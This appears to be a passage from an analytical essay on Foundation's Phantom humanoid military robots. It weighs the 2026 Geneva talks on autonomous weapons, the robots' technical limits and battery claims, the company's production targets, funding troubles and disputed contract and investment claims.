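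Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The framework under discussion in Geneva in early 2026 had the same structure. It would ban systems that are inherently unpredictable or that target people using biometric data such as their faces. It would limit where and for how long other autonomous weapons could operate, and would require that a person be able to stop them at any time. Stop Killer Robots would go further and ban all autonomous weapons that target people.

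### The Geneva conference

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

The mandate for talks ran out in 2026, and the CCW's review conference on November 16–21 had to decide what came next. Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments to agree at the conference to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting such negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

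Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, which draws on Politico's reporting, Russia then blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates therefore talked informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

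At 4:30 on Saturday morning the negotiators announced a compromise. Countries will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

The campaign called the result a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might view it less favourably. The campaign seems closer to the truth, because another optional text would add little. Countries have discussed the subject for more than a decade, and nearly 60 had already signed a non-binding American declaration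 on military AI by late 2024.

Advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia, which did the most to obstruct the meeting. But the American proposal would also have ruled out binding rules for five years. In September, van Rooijen had accused both countries and their allies of trying to weaken an earlier draft, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The American position matters more to Foundation because the US military is the customer it most wants and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

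In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged frustrated governments to "take the issue elsewhere". The obvious place is the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In October, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in one of its committees. Governments have bypassed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons before, to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

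The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties, and they would probably stay out of this one. The treaty could still hurt a company like Foundation. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them, partly because the political climate had made it hard to get sales approved. The United States nevertheless sent cluster munitions from its stockpile to Ukraine in 2023, so such a treaty may do more to discourage companies from making a weapon than to keep a big power from using it.

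### The same rules as drones

Pathak's claim that humanoids need no different treatment from armed drones would be a good reply to a proposal to ban humanoids, but nobody in Geneva has made one. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) defines autonomous weapons by what they do, so a humanoid shape makes no difference. If Pathak accepts equal treatment, he accepts that the proposed rules would cover a Phantom that fires on its own, as they would a drone.

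A Phantom whose operator picks every target would mostly fall outside those rules, as a remotely piloted drone would. But Pathak's exceptions to human approval could conflict with them. Suppose the army sends a Phantom into a building to find one wanted man, Pathak's example of how humanoids could spare civilians. The robot would probably have to recognize him by his face. If jamming then cut the link and the robot shot him on its own, it would have used biometric data to target a person, which the framework would ban. The operator would also have had no way to stop it.

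## Whether the robots work, and whether the company's claims hold up

All of these scenarios require a robot that can get into a building, find someone and use a rifle. No journalist has reported seeing a Phantom do anything close to that.

### What visitors saw

A BBC reporter, whose article Hiru News republished in June 2026, found an MK-1 handling children's blocks to collect data on how objects behave. The robot had no battery, dust or water could damage it, and it could not get up after a fall. Its hands lacked strength and dexterity, and it had no proper wrists. A robot like that could hardly have made supply runs in Ukraine, though other MK-1s may have had batteries.

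The Independent reported that Phantoms collapsed with a loud crash more than once during TIME's visit in late February, and that the founders did not flinch. Falls are normal in a lab that builds legged robots, but a robot that fell in a doorway and could not get up would block the soldiers behind it.

TIME also saw a Phantom hold a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16. Holding a gun that someone has handed over is much easier than picking up, aiming and reloading one. Focal News reported that in July an MK-1 tried to load mortar shells in front of visitors and had not succeeded after 15 minutes. A trained crew can fire a light mortar more than ten times in one minute.

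Demonstrations can also hide how much a person is controlling the robot. In *Humanoid robots going to war?*, an earlier hands-on report, the journalist controlled a Phantom through a virtual-reality headset. WIRED notes that Foundation, like other humanoid companies, often portrays its robots as working autonomously.

### The MK-2

Pathak's answer to most of these problems is the MK-2. He told the BBC that it would withstand the weather, get up after falling and operate for about six hours, and that its new wrists would help it fire weapons. Politis also lists a payload of about 80 kilograms, a three-kilowatt-hour battery, and a tolerance for impacts of nearly 100 G, compared with 12 to 15 G for the MK-1.

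The promised payload has more than tripled. Sacra, an investment research firm, described an earlier plan to raise it by 30 percent, which would have meant about 57 pounds. By February 2026 the figure was 175 pounds, and the company now says 200. Reports of what the MK-1 can carry also vary, from 44 pounds to the 80 given in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026). These figures may come from different tests, since a robot can carry more when it holds the load close to its body, but none of the reports explains how they were measured.

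TIME expected the MK-2 in April. It had not appeared in public by November 14, according to Focal News. Foundation launched it later that month. No outsider seems to have published a test of it since, so its specifications remain the company's claims.

### Could the battery last six hours?

Three kilowatt-hours over six hours is an average of 500 watts. That must power about 20 motors, the cameras and the computer.

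Engineers compare walking machines by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the product of weight and distance. The MK-2 weighs about 88 kilograms, or 870 newtons. If it walked nonstop at the MK-1's top speed of 1.7 meters per second on 500 watts, its cost of transport would be 500 / (870 × 1.7), or about 0.34. In 2005 Steven Collins and colleagues estimated the figure at about 3.2 for Honda's ASIMO humanoid and 0.2 for a person. To walk that fast on 500 watts, the MK-2 would have to be about nine times as efficient as ASIMO and not much less efficient than a person.

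ASIMO is an old design, and newer electric robots do much better. Tesla said in 2022 that its Optimus humanoid would use about 500 watts at a brisk walk. That is also a manufacturer's claim, not an independent measurement, but it suggests six hours is plausible for a Phantom that carries nothing, stays on flat floors and often stands still.

An 80-kilogram load would nearly double the weight the legs have to move. If power use rose in proportion, the battery would last a little over three hours, and stairs or rubble would shorten that further. The shorter runtime would limit supply runs and guard duty but hardly affect a half-hour building search. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), told the BBC that runtime was "plaguing every humanoid company" and that six hours would be "very impressive".

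### Rubble, hands and cardboard boxes

Griffin is more worried about what he calls "open-ended uncertainty". His example is a robot that has to jump through a window of unknown height, land on uneven ground and immediately find its way around an unfamiliar interior. Engineers can train a robot for any one of these tasks if they know the details in advance, but nobody knows them before a raid. He thinks the human shape misleads people into assuming that the robot has human abilities.

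Humanoids that do parkour and kung fu have excellent balance, but WIRED points out that they often need separate training for different terrain, and that handling objects remains a major unsolved problem. Griffin told the BBC that it was still an open question whether Foundation could build hands that can operate a weapon made for people. Pathak's argument that a humanoid can use the army's existing guns and tools depends on those hands.

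An enemy will also try to confuse the robot. Griffin mentioned soldiers who had fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. He was almost certainly referring to a test that Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a detection system to recognize people by having Marines walk around in front of it. Then they challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree.

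The system had learned to recognize walking Marines rather than people in general. A current system, trained on far more images, would probably detect a moving box, but soldiers would then look for another trick, with a strong incentive to find one. The software would have to distinguish fighters from frightened civilians, who also do strange things, such as crawling out of a house under a mattress.

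Griffin was a technical adviser to Boardwalk Robotics, which Foundation bought in 2024, and his institute receives military funding for humanoid research. These ties give him an incentive to be optimistic about the field, so his doubts deserve more weight.

Prahlad Vadakkepat of the National University of Singapore raised a different concern in comments to TIME, asking whether a humanoid that fell next to a baby would know how to land without hurting it, as a person does. The MK-2's tolerance for hard impacts would not protect anyone it fell on. A fully loaded MK-2 would weigh about 370 pounds, so a fall could badly hurt someone, including the soldiers working beside it.

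### Two years or ten

Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer and professor emeritus at MIT, told WIRED he expects it will be more than a decade before humanoids work reliably in complex, unfamiliar places. Even in the lab, he said, a combat humanoid would have to handle varied terrain and buildings, rubble-covered stairs, and blocked doors. He said getting from a solid lab demonstration to a first deployment then takes "always at least 10 years". Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics lab at UC Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology was a decade or more behind expectations.

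Self-driving cars fit Brooks's rule. Several drove themselves around a mock town in a DARPA contest in 2007, but Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020. But the "always" in his rule is probably too strong. Ukraine put drones with automatic targeting into combat much faster, because an army at war accepts failures that a taxi company cannot. Brooks also co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to doubt legged robots.

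Colby Adcock of Scout AI, who sits on the board of his brother's humanoid company, Figure AI, told TIME that humanoids were "probably a couple years out" from combat. A roboticist who knows Foundation, speaking anonymously to protect business relationships, agreed with Pathak about sending humanoids through doors first and pointed to the house-to-house fighting in Fallujah. The roboticist was even more optimistic than Adcock, telling WIRED that the idea was "so close to feasible" that it was surprising armies were not already using such robots.

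These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different jobs. A robot that a soldier steers from across the street, just to get through a door and look around, needs little judgment of its own and could well be close. Brooks is talking about a robot that handles the whole building by itself, which is much closer to what Pathak describes when he says a humanoid could walk in and "go directly to the target".

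### Wheels and four legs

An army may not need a humanoid for the easier job. Dean Fankhauser, who runs the humanoid advisory firm Robozaps, told the BBC that four-legged robots cross terrain faster and more efficiently. Drones and some ground robots already carry explosives and other loads in Ukraine. Fankhauser said today's commercial humanoids can barely pack boxes in a warehouse, "let alone open a door", and called the idea of China fighting effectively with them in a war over Taiwan today "fanciful". He said this might change in five or ten years.

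Robozaps also runs a marketplace for commercial robots, so Fankhauser would profit if more people wanted humanoids. That makes his skepticism more credible, though he is judging by commercial machines and may not have seen the best military prototypes.

Boston Dynamics showed a four-legged robot with an arm opening a door in 2018, a task that was supposed to favor the human form. Wheeled machines are also much easier to build in quantity. According to The Next Web, the German company ARX Robotics is scaling up to 1,800 ground robots a year at a British plant. A humanoid still has an advantage where one machine must climb a ladder, drive a Humvee and then fire its gun, but no Phantom has been shown doing these things.

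### Ten robots

Foundation planned to build 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). That plan required a 250-fold increase in the first year alone. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times as *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* (2026) reported that around ten had been deployed. Tangermann reports that Pathak gave that figure himself and said some of the robots were with the Air Force. The company may have built more than it deployed, but it is very unlikely to have built thousands.

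The planned price depends on making robots in such numbers. A Phantom costs about $150,000 to buy or $100,000 a year to lease. Pathak told TIME that each would probably cost less than $20,000 once Foundation had made half a million, which would take more than twelve years at 40,000 a year. An army of 200,000 would cost $30 billion at today's price and $4 billion at the price he hopes for.

This also undercuts Pathak's complaint that America spends far more on its weapons than its opponents spend on theirs. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, so an enemy that used one to destroy a $150,000 robot would have the kind of cost advantage he wants to end.

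Money is another obstacle. In spring 2026 The Next Web put Foundation's total funding at roughly $21 million. Building 10,000 robots would cost $200 million even at $20,000 each. On October 30 the company failed to pay its staff, after Pathak borrowed $4.6 million from it for personal use, according to a CNBC report summarized by Wilkins (2026) in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*. Employees also lost health benefits, IBTimes UK reported in *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance* (2026).

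Pathak told employees on November 8 that this was "a timing issue, not an existential one for the company". He was counting on Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate that was considering a $150 million investment. The deal had not closed two weeks later, according to *South Korea's Base Group Prepares a $150 Million Lifeline* (Faisal, 2026). Foundation could build far more than ten robots with that money, but probably not tens of thousands.

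### When weapons tests begin

In the summer of 2026, Pathak gave three different accounts of weapons testing. In June he told the BBC that weaponization was already part of the testing in Ukraine, while the American pilot involved only handling weapons. In July he told WIRED that Foundation would "probably unveil something in the next couple of months". That month he also told Euronews Next that tests of weapon options might begin in 2027.

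The two July statements are compatible, since a company can show a weapon months before testing it. The June statement is harder to reconcile with them, and harder still with the evidence that the robots never entered Ukraine. The company does not appear to have held an unveiling by early December.

### The $24 million and Eric Trump

Foundation says it has research contracts worth $24 million with the Army, Navy and Air Force. When WIRED asked about them, the company gave details of five. It had inherited two from Boardwalk, and three came through IHMC. WIRED concluded that Foundation did not appear to have won any new government money on its own.

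Focal News found no $24 million award to Foundation in federal records, only four contracts worth $3.22 million held by Boardwalk, now a Foundation subsidiary. NBC Bay Area counted at least $18 million in federal data, according to Abdullahi. The larger totals probably include work that IHMC won. The contracts are real, but they are weaker evidence of the Pentagon's confidence in Phantom than the $24 million figure suggests.

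Eric Trump, the president's son, is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. After he promoted the contracts on television, Senator Elizabeth Warren called them "corruption in plain sight" and asked whether the Pentagon was "a cash machine for Trump's kids". Foundation replied that he had invested before becoming an adviser and that he and the company agreed about bringing manufacturing back to the United States, according to the Chinese trade site RFID世界网's *这家机器人公司拟向俄乌战场部署人形机器人士兵* (2026).

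That reply doesn't answer the criticism, because an investor gains from a government contract whether or not he also gives advice. WIRED's finding is a better defense, because if the contracts came from Boardwalk and IHMC, Trump's name may have had little to do with them. But that defense would not apply to any new contract that Foundation wins while Trump's father is president, and Pathak says he is negotiating some.

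### General Motors

In June 2024, when Foundation was about two months old, CNBC reported that the company was telling potential investors that General Motors had committed to invest and placed a $300 million order. A GM spokesman said the carmaker had "never had an agreement of any kind with the company" and called any claims to the contrary fabricated, according to NECN. LeBlanc confirmed GM's account and said he was embarrassed that the marketing materials existed.

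Critics also cite the bankruptcy of Pathak's previous company, Synapse, but that is weak evidence of whether Phantom works. The GM episode is more relevant because the Ukraine trial followed the same pattern of an impressive claim, a denial from the supposed partner and then a partial or full concession from LeBlanc. Army buyers would be wise to test an MK-2 themselves, preferably on rubble-covered stairs.
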